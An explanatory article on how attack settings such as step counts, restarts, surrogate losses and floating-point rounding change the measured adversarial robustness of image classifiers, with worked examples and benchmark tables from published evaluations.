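# How attack settings change measured adversarial robustness

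## What a robustness number measures and how an attack produces it

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to cause a machine-learning model to make a mistake. The standard example, given in lecture notes from MIT CSAIL, is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that a classifier puts in the wrong class. Malware detectors, spam filters and voice assistants have the same weakness. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct answers under such changes. Most evidence about a particular model's robustness comes from attacking it. An evaluator searches for harmful changes to each image in a test set and counts the images for which the search finds none. The count therefore depends on the search as well as the model.

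Before an attack can run, somebody has to fix which changes are allowed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Much work on images settles the first two in the same way: any wrong class counts as success, and the attacker has white-box access, meaning the whole model with its weights. What remains is the set of permitted changes, and "threat model" often means just that set. A typical one lets the attacker move every pixel value by at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. For an image x with d pixel values between 0 and 1, the permitted set is

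S(x) = { z in [0, 1]^d : ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε }

where the max-norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. Other norms give other sets. The Euclidean norm limits the overall size of the change, so an attacker can spend most of the allowance on a few pixels. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, and the customary max-norm budget there is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

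Real attackers do not respect such limits, and Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models highly limited. They defend the definition as precise enough to test, and argue that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. A robustness figure can be interpreted only if its norm and ε are stated.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly at every point of S(x). It is hard to measure because it depends on the worst point in S(x). An evaluator can estimate ordinary accuracy by averaging over a few hundred sampled images, but sampling reveals very little about a worst case. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion. Checking every point is also infeasible.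 Even if the attacker may use only whole brightness steps, a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has 17^3,072 permitted versions at ε = 8/255, a number with more than 3,700 digits.

So evaluators search, and the search returns one point, a(x). The measured figure is the share of inputs with a(x) correctly classified, and

measured robust accuracy ≥ true robust accuracy

for any attack whatever, good or bad, as long as a(x) lies in S(x). An input that is safe at every point of the set is safe at a(x), while an input that is safe at a(x) may still fail somewhere else. The same fact has a version in terms of loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse: the search returns a lower bound on the worst loss in the set, and hence an upper bound on robust accuracy. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, put it this way and warn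 of a false sense of security.

Ordinary test error can be above or below the true value by chance, and a larger test set reduces this difference. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) points out that an attack can only underestimate the true risk, and that testing on more images does not correct the underestimate. The paper calls the gap between true and measured risk the model's obscurity to that attack.

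A successful attack, by contrast, proves that the model is not robust on that input, since anyone can check that the altered image is within budget and that the model gets it wrong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one working attack refutes a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can work. For a few models, a mathematical proof covers the whole set S(x) for some inputs, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, lists a small network with 32.24% proven robust accuracy and 32.64% under attack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. The same network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Most of the other models on the list have only the upper bound that attacks provide.

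### What the search climbs

Gradient-based attacks cannot directly maximize classification error. The error is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so it is flat everywhere except at the boundary between classes, where it jumps, and its gradient cannot be used to find that boundary. Attacks therefore maximize a smooth substitute, called the surrogate loss.

Surrogates start from the logits z₁, …, z_K, the raw scores that a classifier computes for its K classes; the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

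p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

which are positive and sum to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The two commonest surrogates are the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the probability of the true class falls, and the margin loss, which compares the true class's logit with the best wrong one.

Increasing a surrogate loss doesn't always achieve the goal it stands in for. For example, an attack that lowers the probability of the true class from 0.95 to 0.6 greatly increases the cross-entropy loss without changing the prediction.

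### Projected gradient descent, line by line

The standard search is projected gradient descent, PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to train robust networks and to test them. Despite the name it climbs, since the attacker wants a high loss. In outline, close to the version that Gowal and colleagues give:

```
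 1  best ← x
 2  for each of R restarts:
 3      pick a surrogate loss L
 4      z ← a starting point in S(x)
 5      for each of K steps:
 6          g ← gradient of L at z
 7          z ← z + α · sign(g)
 8          z ← the point of S(x) nearest to z
 9          if z is a better attack than best: best ← z
10  return best
```

Lines 2 and 3 require choosing the number of restarts R and the surrogate loss, and the loss can differ between restarts. Line 4 requires choosing whether a run starts at the original image or at a random point in the permitted set. With several restarts, the random start makes the runs differ.

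Line 5 sets the number of steps, K. Each step needs one forward pass through the model to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient g. For each pixel value, g gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases.

The sign in line 7 comes from the max-norm. For a small move δ, the loss changes by about g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d. If no single δ_i may exceed α in size, that sum is largest when every δ_i equals +α or −α, whichever matches the sign of g_i. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the full α, regardless of how steep the gradient is there. Under a Euclidean limit, the same reasoning gives a move along g itself, scaled to length α. The evaluator picks the step size α and may also replace the sign rule. Gowal and colleagues mostly preferred Adam, an optimizer common in network training that keeps running averages of past gradients. With K = 1,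 α = ε and a start at the original image, the procedure reduces to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the earliest attacks.

Line 8 is the projection. For the max-norm, it clips every value to the range from x_i − ε to x_i + ε, and then to the range from 0 to 1. With a budget of 0.031 and a step of 0.003, a pixel that starts at 0.500 reaches 0.533 after eleven upward steps. The projection returns it to 0.531, where it stays until its gradient changes sign.

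Line 9 affects the result because a step can overshoot, so the last point of a run may be worse for the attacker than an earlier one. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) notes that many attack implementations return the last point anyway. The evaluator also has to decide how to compare points. Gowal and colleagues use the loss the evaluator actually cares about; if that is the yes-or-no loss, the run can stop at the first misclassification. The PGD variant in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) instead keeps the point with the highest surrogate loss. It also sets its own step size.

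The customary choices for most of these settings are sign steps, cross-entropy loss and a fixed α of around ε/10. Gowal and colleagues found this combination suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested over a year.

### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

PGD takes ε as given and looks for the highest loss inside it. A minimum-norm attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that produces an error. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set it up as

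minimize D(x, x + δ) such that the model assigns x + δ to class t, and x + δ is in [0, 1]^d

with D a distance and t a wrong class of the attacker's choosing. If any wrong class will do, the condition is just that the prediction differs from the true label.

The output is a distance for each input, which evaluators often summarize by the mean or the median. The distances also give robust accuracy. If d_x is the distance found for input x, set to zero for inputs the model already gets wrong, then the attack success rate at budget ε is the share of inputs with d_x ≤ ε, and robust accuracy is one minus that share. A single run therefore gives a whole curve of robust accuracy, which starts at the accuracy on unaltered images at ε = 0 and falls as ε grows, whereas a fixed-budget run gives one point on that curve. The error is still one-sided, because the distance an attack finds is never smaller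 than the true minimum.

The distance in the objective should match the norm of the threat model. Locus Lab (2019) notes in a tutorial on attacks that some attacks suit one kind of permitted region better than another, and the effect can be large.

### One model, measured many times

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) proposed TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. This training method penalizes a network for changing its prediction between an image and a perturbed copy. They released a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, with ε = 0.031 in the max-norm, and invited others to attack it. It classifies 84.92% of the unaltered test images correctly. Its measured robust accuracy has changed since its release, even though the weights are the same.

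| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM, a single step | 61.06% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% |
| PGD, tuned, 50 steps × 20 restarts | 54.05% |
| FAB, a minimum-norm attack (June 2019) | 53.44% |
| AutoAttack, four attacks combined | 53.08% |
| MultiTargeted, PGD aimed at each wrong class in turn (October 2019) | 53.07% |
| EWR-PGD (December 2020) | 52.92% |

The tuned PGD figure is from Gowal and colleagues. They give the 1,000-step result as 56.53%, but the table in Zhang and colleagues' own paper gives 56.43%. The other figures are on the project's leaderboard, and Ecosyste.ms' *TRADES* page has a copy of it.

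The test set has 10,000 images, so a hundredth of a percentage point is one image. Going from 20 steps to 1,000 took fifty times as much compute and broke 18 more images. Gowal and colleagues' tuned version also takes 1,000 gradient steps per image, split into twenty runs of fifty, and it broke another 238. This comparison somewhat overstates the tuned attack's advantage, because finding it required a search over a grid of variants, which also took compute. Still, anyone who had watched the figure barely move between 20 and 1,000 steps would have concluded that the attack had converged and that the true figure was about 56%. By the end of 2020 attackers had found adversarial examples for 351 images that the 1,000-step attack had failed to break, and the true figure may be lower still.

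The leaderboard also includes results that should not be read as measures of robustness. DeepFool, another minimum-norm attack, gives 61.38% in its max-norm form and 81.55% in its Euclidean form. An attack listed under Carlini and Wagner's name gives 81.24%, barely below the accuracy on unaltered images. The same mismatch is the likely reason, because an attack that keeps the Euclidean size of a change small does not necessarily keep every pixel within 0.031 of its original value.

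The inflated number hardly distorted the comparison between defences in this case. The TRADES network led the earlier one by Mądry and colleagues by 9.4 points in the originally reported figures, and by 9.0 when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on both. Other comparisons changed much more. Of the 49 models without random components that they tested, 13 scored more than 10 points below the figures their designers had reported, and 8 scored more than 30 points below. One fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, which moved it from well above the network by Mądry and colleagues to well below it.

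Gradient masking is a common cause of such large falls. It is any property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to a few coarse levels before classification, a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the output. The gradient in line 6 is then zero and PGD stays where it started, although the misclassified images are still inside the permitted set. Randomness in the model can have a similar effect by making each gradient unreliable, and so can very deep chains of computation, in which gradients shrink to nothing or become extremely large. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on such effects. They built attacks to get round these effects and broke six of the seven defences completely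 and one partly. Uesato and colleagues got similar results by estimating the slope from finite changes to the input instead of computing gradients. Their approach cut the CIFAR-10 accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classifying them, from 75% to below 10%.

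## Cross-entropy, margin and scale-free losses

Gradient masking depends on the attack's loss function as well as on the model. The same network can have useful gradients under one surrogate loss and none under another, and an evaluator who happens to pick the second will report a high robust accuracy. For an input with true class y and logits z₁, …, z_K, three losses in common use are

cross-entropy: CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

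margin: M = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

difference of logits ratio: DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ is the largest logit and z₍₃₎ the third largest. The margin loss also goes by the name CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner. Croce and Hein introduced DLR, which is the margin loss divided by another gap between logits.

The margin loss and DLR are both negative when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong. At zero, the true class ties with another class, which *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) counts as an error. Cross-entropy has no single threshold that separates right from wrong. If it is below log 2 (about 0.69), the true class has more than half of the probability, so the classifier is right. If it is above log K (2.30 for ten classes), the true class has less than 1/K of the probability, so the classifier is wrong. Between those values, the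 loss alone doesn't show whether the attack has succeeded.

Suppose an attack can reach two points, and the first class is the true one. At the first point, the logits are (1, 0.9, 0.9). The true class has a probability of 0.36 and the cross-entropy is 1.03, but the prediction is still correct. At the second point, the logits are (1, 1.1, −3). The prediction is wrong, yet the cross-entropy is only 0.75. An attack that kept the point with the higher cross-entropy would return the first point and miss the misclassification. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a similar example with a two-dimensional input and a budget of 0.8. Maximizing cross-entropy moves the input by 0.8 along one axis, and the prediction stays correct. Maximizing the margin loss moves it the same distance diagonally, and the prediction changes. Neither example depends on rounding. The conflict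 disappears with only two classes, because cross-entropy is then log(1 + e^M), where M is the margin loss, so the two losses always rise together.

### The gradient of cross-entropy

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The derivative of log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)) with respect to z_i is e^(z_i) divided by the whole sum, which is just p_i. The term −z_y contributes a further −1 for the true class. The chain rule then gives

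∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the input. Since the probabilities sum to one, p_y − 1 is minus the sum of all the other p_i, and the expression regroups as

∇CE = Σ_{i≠y} p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y)

Each bracket is the direction that closes the gap between the true class and one rival, and its weight is that rival's probability. The margin loss has a single such term, with weight one: ∇M = ∇z_r − ∇z_y, where r is the strongest rival. When one rival is well ahead of the others, the cross-entropy and margin gradients point in almost the same direction. This fits Gowal and colleagues' finding that the two losses do about equally well on most models and that the margin loss is sometimes slightly better.

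The weights in the cross-entropy gradient add up to 1 − p_y, which is tiny for a confident network. Rounding can make this a problem even for a max-norm attack, which would be unaffected in exact arithmetic because its sign step discards the size of the gradient.

### How large logits erase the gradient

If the logits are (30, 5, 0) and the first class is the true one, the rival's probability is about e^(−25), or 1.4 × 10^(−11). The third class has about 9 × 10^(−14), and the true class has the rest. The 32-bit numbers near 1 are spaced roughly 10^(−7) apart, so the computer stores p_y as exactly 1, and the coefficient p_y − 1 becomes exactly 0. The rival's coefficient stays nonzero because 32-bit numbers can represent very small values when they aren't added to a much larger number.

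The computed gradient is therefore nonzero but wrong. It is about 1.4 × 10^(−11) times ∇z₂, when it should be about 1.4 × 10^(−11) times (∇z₂ − ∇z₁). If brightening a pixel by one unit raises the true logit by 3 and the rival's by 1, the attacker should darken the pixel, which narrows the gap by 2 per unit. The computed gradient has the opposite sign, so PGD brightens it. A program could avoid this error by computing the true-class coefficient as minus the sum of the other probabilities.

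Dividing the logits by 10 gives (3, 0.5, 0). The true-class probability falls to 0.88, and the three coefficients become −0.12, 0.07 and 0.04, which a computer can handle without numerical problems. The prediction stays the same, but the second class's share of the weight on the rival classes falls from over 99% to 62%. The attack therefore gives more weight to the third class, which is less likely to overtake the true class.

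In 32-bit arithmetic, the true-class coefficient rounds to zero once the true logit exceeds the largest other logit by more than about 17. The whole gradient becomes zero when the gap exceeds about 104, because e^(−104) is below the smallest positive number the format can hold. On hardware that treats the very smallest values as zero, this second limit is about 87. If the softmax runs in 16-bit arithmetic, the two limits drop to about 8 and 17. Small coefficients may also reach zero earlier, as the backward pass multiplies them through the layers.

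Croce and Hein tested the division on a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, with ε = 0.031, on 1,000 test images, using the original logits and then the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. All four versions make identical predictions and are equally robust. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

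Their results on the full test set show how large the error can be. The network's accuracy on unaltered images is 81.30%. PGD on cross-entropy lowered it to 78.94% at each of three step sizes, with and without momentum, and so did APGD, the self-tuning version of PGD. With the margin loss, one of the same PGD settings lowered it to 40.21%. The seven cross-entropy attacks agreed to the hundredth of a point because none of them had a gradient to follow, so their agreement was not evidence of convergence.

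Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, build the rescaling into the loss. They start from an earlier loss called MIFPE, which divides the logits by the gap between the two largest and then applies cross-entropy. The gap is treated as a constant during differentiation. For example, the logits (30, 5, 0) become (1.2, 0.2, 0), which gives a true-class probability of 0.60. Multiplying all the original logits by the same positive number would give the same result.

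MIFPE sets the rescaled gap to 1, a value chosen by trial and error, while Yu and colleagues look for the value t that minimizes a bound on the relative rounding error. As long as the prediction is still correct, this means maximizing c(1 − p), where c is t divided by the original gap and p is the rescaled probability of the top class. Increasing t raises c but lowers 1 − p. With two classes, the expression is proportional to t/(1 + e^t), which peaks at t ≈ 1.28, close to MIFPE's value of 1. Yu and colleagues report that their tuned loss beats cross-entropy, margin, DLR and MIFPE on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST.

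Another objection to the margin loss and DLR is that they discard most of the logits, which might weaken an attack. But a loss that includes every logit can grow because the logits of several wrong classes rise together, even if none exceeds the correct class's logit, as at the point (1, 0.9, 0.9).

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) isolates the numerical problem unusually well. It studies attacks on two-class classifiers that read marks on ballots. Against one of them, a vision transformer, APGD on cross-entropy failed for some images even at ε = 255/255, where the attacker may replace the image entirely. Extensive tuning did not help. The researchers switched to DLR without its denominator, which needs a third logit, leaving the margin loss. In exact arithmetic the switch would have made no difference. With two classes the losses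 rise and fall together, so their gradients have the same signs, and every comparison APGD uses to set its step size comes out the same. Rounding is therefore the likely cause of the failure.

### Seven objectives and a distilled network

Years earlier, Carlini and Wagner had compared seven objectives for their targeted minimum-norm attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The attack replaces the requirement that the model predict the target class with a penalty, and minimizes D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ). The objective f should be zero or negative when the model predicts the target class, and c sets the weight of f relative to the distance D. For each of 1,000 random MNIST cases, they searched for a good c in 20 rounds, with 10,000 optimizer steps per round. The table gives their results for one of three ways of keeping pixel values valid.

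| Objective f | Mean Euclidean distance, random target | Success, random target | Success, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁: cross-entropy for the target | 4.35 | 100% | 100% |
| f₂: gap between probabilities, cut off at zero | 3.22 | 44% | 18% |
| f₃: smoothed gap between probabilities | 3.47 | 44% | 17% |
| f₄: shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% | 24% |
| f₅: logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% | 100% |
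| f₆: gap between logits, cut off at zero | 3.47 | 100% | 100% |
| f₇: smoothed gap between logits | 3.53 | 100% | 100% |

The distances cover only successful attacks, so the 3.22 for f₂ describes the easier 44% of cases. Carlini and Wagner chose f₆, the targeted form of the margin loss, and found the same ranking on CIFAR-10.

They explain that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the path from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary. They measured an average gradient of about 2^(−20) at the original image and 2^(−1) at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is then about a million times too large later on, when distance has almost no effect on the search.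 For f₄ the average c was 10⁶. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) also recommends objectives on the logits, because a loss can vary exponentially where logits vary roughly linearly. In its tests on two small CIFAR-10 networks, the default logit objective succeeded on every image.

The explanation fits the objectives built directly on probabilities better than it fits f₁, the cross-entropy loss, although Carlini and Wagner apply it to both. When an attack minimizes −log p_t for a chosen target t, the weights in the gradient add up to 1 − p_t, which is close to one at the start, when the target is unlikely. Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, also acknowledges that two of the equations printed in the table are wrong in ways that rescaling a constant would fix, but doesn't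 say which two. The printed f₅ takes the logarithm of a negative number. With the most natural correction, it equals cross-entropy minus a constant and would have the same gradient as f₁, yet the table gives different results for the two. The poor distance for cross-entropy is therefore weak evidence against that loss. The comparison between f₂ and f₆ is much better evidence, since f₆ only replaces the probabilities in f₂ with logits, and success rose from 44% to 100%.

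Carlini and Wagner tested defensive distillation. This defence first trains a network with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature T, then trains a second network of the same shape on the first one's output probabilities, again at temperature T. The second network is then used at T = 1. Early tests suggested that this cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

Because its logits are divided by T in training, the second network learns to make them about T times larger. With T = 100, the sum of the absolute values of the logits averaged 482, against 5.8 for an undistilled network. At T = 1, the softmax output for the predicted class was then so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic usually rounded the other probabilities, and the gradient, to zero. Attacks on logit gaps found adversarial examples for every image. Dividing the logits by T also made an older attack based on cross-entropy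 work again, but not the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with newer attacks on 100 test images. Robust accuracy was 95% in the original evaluation, 99% under APGD on cross-entropy, and 0% under APGD on DLR. Both APGD attacks used the same automatic step-size rule, which cannot help when the gradient is zero. PGD on the logits, without DLR, reduced robust accuracy to 1%, so bypassing the softmax was the decisive change.

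### What dividing by a logit gap does

Adding the same number to every logit leaves all three losses unchanged. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes cross-entropy and the margin loss but not DLR. For example, the logits (30, 5, 0) give a DLR of −25/30 and (3, 0.5, 0) give −2.5/3, both about −0.83. Neither operation changes the classifier's decision. The margin loss is less sensitive to rescaling than cross-entropy because its gradient scales in proportion to the logits rather than exponentially, and sign steps use only the gradient's sign. Only an extreme scaling factor would reduce that gradient to zero.

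When the prediction is correct, DLR lies between −1 and 0. Croce and Hein intend the denominator to favour points where the second logit is close to the first and the third is well below them, because the decision is about to change there. However, the denominator also lets an attack raise the loss by lowering the third logit, which doesn't bring the prediction closer to changing. For example, if the logits are (30, 5, 0) and the first belongs to the true class, lowering the third by 10 raises DLR from −0.83 to −0.63 but leaves the gap between the top two at 25. Lowering the true class's logit by 10 instead narrows that gap to 15 but raises DLR only to −0.75. This may be one reason why DLR did worse than the margin loss on the Atzmon network, where the same PGD settings left 50.03% accuracy with DLR and 40.21% with the margin loss. Croce and Hein use a different denominator for the targeted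 version of DLR.

The ratio becomes unreliable when the top three logits are almost equal. The denominator is then the difference of nearly identical numbers, which has few correct digits, and dividing by it magnifies the rounding error.

This happened with Deep Neural Rejection, a defence that adds an extra class for inputs that look like attacks. The attacker has to reach a wrong class without landing in the rejection class. On 100 images, Pintor and colleagues measured 2% robust accuracy with APGD on cross-entropy and 20% with APGD on DLR. They inspected the model's outputs by hand and found that the scores tended to be all the same. The final layer gives low scores to anything far from the training data, so the denominator of DLR becomes extremely small as an attack moves the input away from that data.

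They found a larger gap when they tested one detector from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", a defence that combines several detectors of adversarial inputs. Measured robustness was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR, and they attribute the difference to the DLR attack's failure to get past the model's rejection of suspicious inputs. They also report results for five other defences, and the ranking of the two losses varies by defence.

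| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all (jagged loss surface) | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression, attacked through an unprotected copy | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
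| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The last column comes from attacks that Pintor and colleagues adapted to each defence after diagnosing what had gone wrong. Each row uses 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little. For k-winners-take-all and JPEG compression, neither standard loss came near the adapted attack, so a better loss would not have been enough.

Cross-entropy has an advantage when an attack must do more than barely change the prediction. It keeps rising as the true class loses probability, even after the input is misclassified, but DLR doesn't always. When the true class has fallen to third place, DLR's numerator and denominator are the same difference in logits, so the loss is exactly 1 and its gradient is zero. The choice of loss therefore matters against a model with random components, because an input that only just crosses the decision boundary may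 be classified correctly at the next evaluation. Croce and Hein tested nine such cases, and cross-entropy gave the lower accuracy in all nine, by 0.6 to 5.4 points.

### Average accuracy over 43 models

They also ran the broadest comparison of the three losses, on 43 models without random components, all trained for max-norm robustness. Each attack ran for 100 steps with five restarts. For PGD, they tried three step sizes, each with and without momentum. A step size of ε/4 with momentum was most often the best of these six versions for every loss.

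| Average robust accuracy | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Cross-entropy is more than 4 points worse on these averages, but a few models account for most of its gap to DLR. With the PGD version in the table, cross-entropy gave a lower accuracy than DLR on 25 of the 43 models, and a lower accuracy than the margin loss on 17. Its advantage on those models was mostly small, while on some others it was far behind. On one network that Pang and colleagues published in 2020, accuracy was 85.72% under cross-entropy and 0.58% under DLR. That network alone accounts for 2.0 of the 4.4 points between the two averages. Without the four models with the largest gaps, which include the Atzmon network, the average difference on the other 39 is about 0.9 points.

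DLR's 0.9-point lead over the margin loss under APGD also depends on a few models. Without three networks whose gradients are poorly suited to ordinary attacks, the margin loss would be ahead. Taking the best PGD or APGD result for each loss, Croce and Hein found the margin loss up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better. They prefer DLR because it fails less severely. In a similar comparison on models trained for Euclidean robustness, the losses differed very little.

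The averages depend on which models are in the collection. These came from defence papers from 2018 to 2020, several of which later attacks broke, and they mix datasets and perturbation budgets. Cross-entropy would have looked about as good as its competitors in a sample with fewer masked gradients, and DLR would probably have looked worse in one with more detectors and randomized defences. The figures show that an evaluation with cross-entropy alone can be wrong by 85 points on a model that a different loss breaks almost completely, but they don't identify a loss that is safe to use alone on a new defence. Running the attack once with cross-entropy and once with a loss on the logits doubles the computation and guards against the worst errors of both. Some attacks mix or switch losses within a single run.

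## Attacks that change their loss as they run

An attack that keeps one loss throughout can get stuck on an input that another loss would have broken. Cross-entropy got stuck in the earlier two-dimensional example, and the margin loss can get stuck too. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe a linear classifier that computes three logits from an input (x₁, x₂):

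z₁ = 0.3x₁ − 0.3x₂,  z₂ = x₁ − 0.01x₂,  z₃ = −0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂

The input (−0.45, −0.8) belongs to class 1 and has logits of about 0.11, −0.44 and −0.49. Class 2 is the strongest rival, so the margin loss pushes the input towards it, but the boundary with class 2 is 0.72 away in Euclidean distance and the boundary with class 3 is only 0.50 away. With a budget of 0.6, the margin-loss attack reaches the edge of the permitted disc before it reaches class 2, and the projection returns it to the same point at every later step. Cross-entropy gives the two rivals almost equal weight, so it moves the input in a direction between them. With steps twice as long as the budget, it reaches class 3 at the second step. (The paper sets the budget at 0.4, but with these numbers no misclassified point lies that close.) An attack that began with cross-entropy and then switched to the margin loss would also succeed,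 because class 3 is already the strongest rival after one step.

### A term that fades out

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, add a temporary term to the margin loss. Their attack, GAMA, maximizes

L = max_{i≠y} p_i(x′) − p_y(x′) + λ ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖²

where x is the original image, x′ the current attacked image, and p the vector of class probabilities. Antoniou and colleagues describe the added term as a distance between logits, but the original formula uses probabilities in both parts. The weight λ starts at 50 and falls in equal steps to zero over the first 25 of 100 iterations. After that, the attack maximizes the margin between probabilities alone.

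The gradient of the added term is

2λ Σ_i (p_i(x′) − p_i(x)) ∇p_i(x′)

so a class gets more weight the further its probability has already moved. Suppose the first few steps have shifted 0.1 of probability from the true class to one rival. With λ near 50, that rival's gradient has a weight of 2 × 50 × 0.1 = 10 in this term, while the strongest rival's gradient has a weight of 1 in the margin. The attack therefore keeps pushing towards a class that has responded, even if another wrong class has a higher probability. Sriramanan and colleagues compare the effect to momentum. At the original image every difference is zero and the term has no gradient, but the attack starts from noise that moves each pixel up or down by ε. The term also grows if the true class becomes more probable, so it could work against the attack if it never faded.

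In single runs of 100 steps on the TRADES network, PGD left 54.19% accuracy when it used the margin between logits and 53.94% when it used the margin between probabilities. Adding the distance term lowered this to 53.73%, and the complete attack lowered it to 53.29%. In ten-step attacks, where λ stayed constant, the distance term made no useful difference.

Switching to probabilities gained a quarter of a point here, but it can make the attack much weaker on a network with large logits. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) tested GAMA on the Atzmon network, where the top two logits usually differ by thousands and the probabilities have no usable gradient. Accuracy was 79.69% under GAMA, slightly higher than under plain cross-entropy, and 40.07% under PGD on the logit margin.

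### One gradient outweighs the other

The margin loss is z_r − z_y, the strongest rival class's logit minus the true class's logit. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies cases where the gradient of one term outweighs the other and sends the attack in the wrong direction. Suppose an attacker may shift a single pixel by any δ from −2 to 2. The rival logit is 2 − 2δ. The true logit is 4 − 3δ for δ between −1/3 and 1/3, and is constant on either side.

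| Shift δ | −2 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival logit z_r | 6 | 2.67 | 2 | 1.33 | −2 |
| True logit z_y | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Margin z_r − z_y | 1 | −2.33 | −2 | −1.67 | −5 |

At δ = 0, the slope of z_r is −2 and the slope of −z_y is +3. The margin z_r − z_y therefore has slope +1, so an attack that maximizes it increases δ. This attack gets stuck near δ = 1/3, where the true logit z_y stops falling and the prediction is still correct. An attack that maximizes z_r alone would decrease δ to −2, where the prediction is wrong even though z_y is higher than at the start.

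Margin decomposition, the attack that Ma and colleagues propose, uses

L = z_r or −z_y, for the first 20 steps
L = z_r − z_y, for the remaining 80 steps

and alternates between the two single terms from one restart to the next. They tested it on 17 CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255. The table shows the four with the most distorted gradients and two ordinary adversarially trained networks.

| Training method | PGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | PGD after two random-direction steps | Margin decomposition |
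|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 52.87% | 50.85% | 45.07% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 51.82% | 44.89% | 42.16% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 50.54% | 46.32% | 39.91% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 46.36% | 44.73% | 39.39% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.45% | 60.73% | 62.14% | 60.19% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 51.22% | 47.23% | 44.70% |

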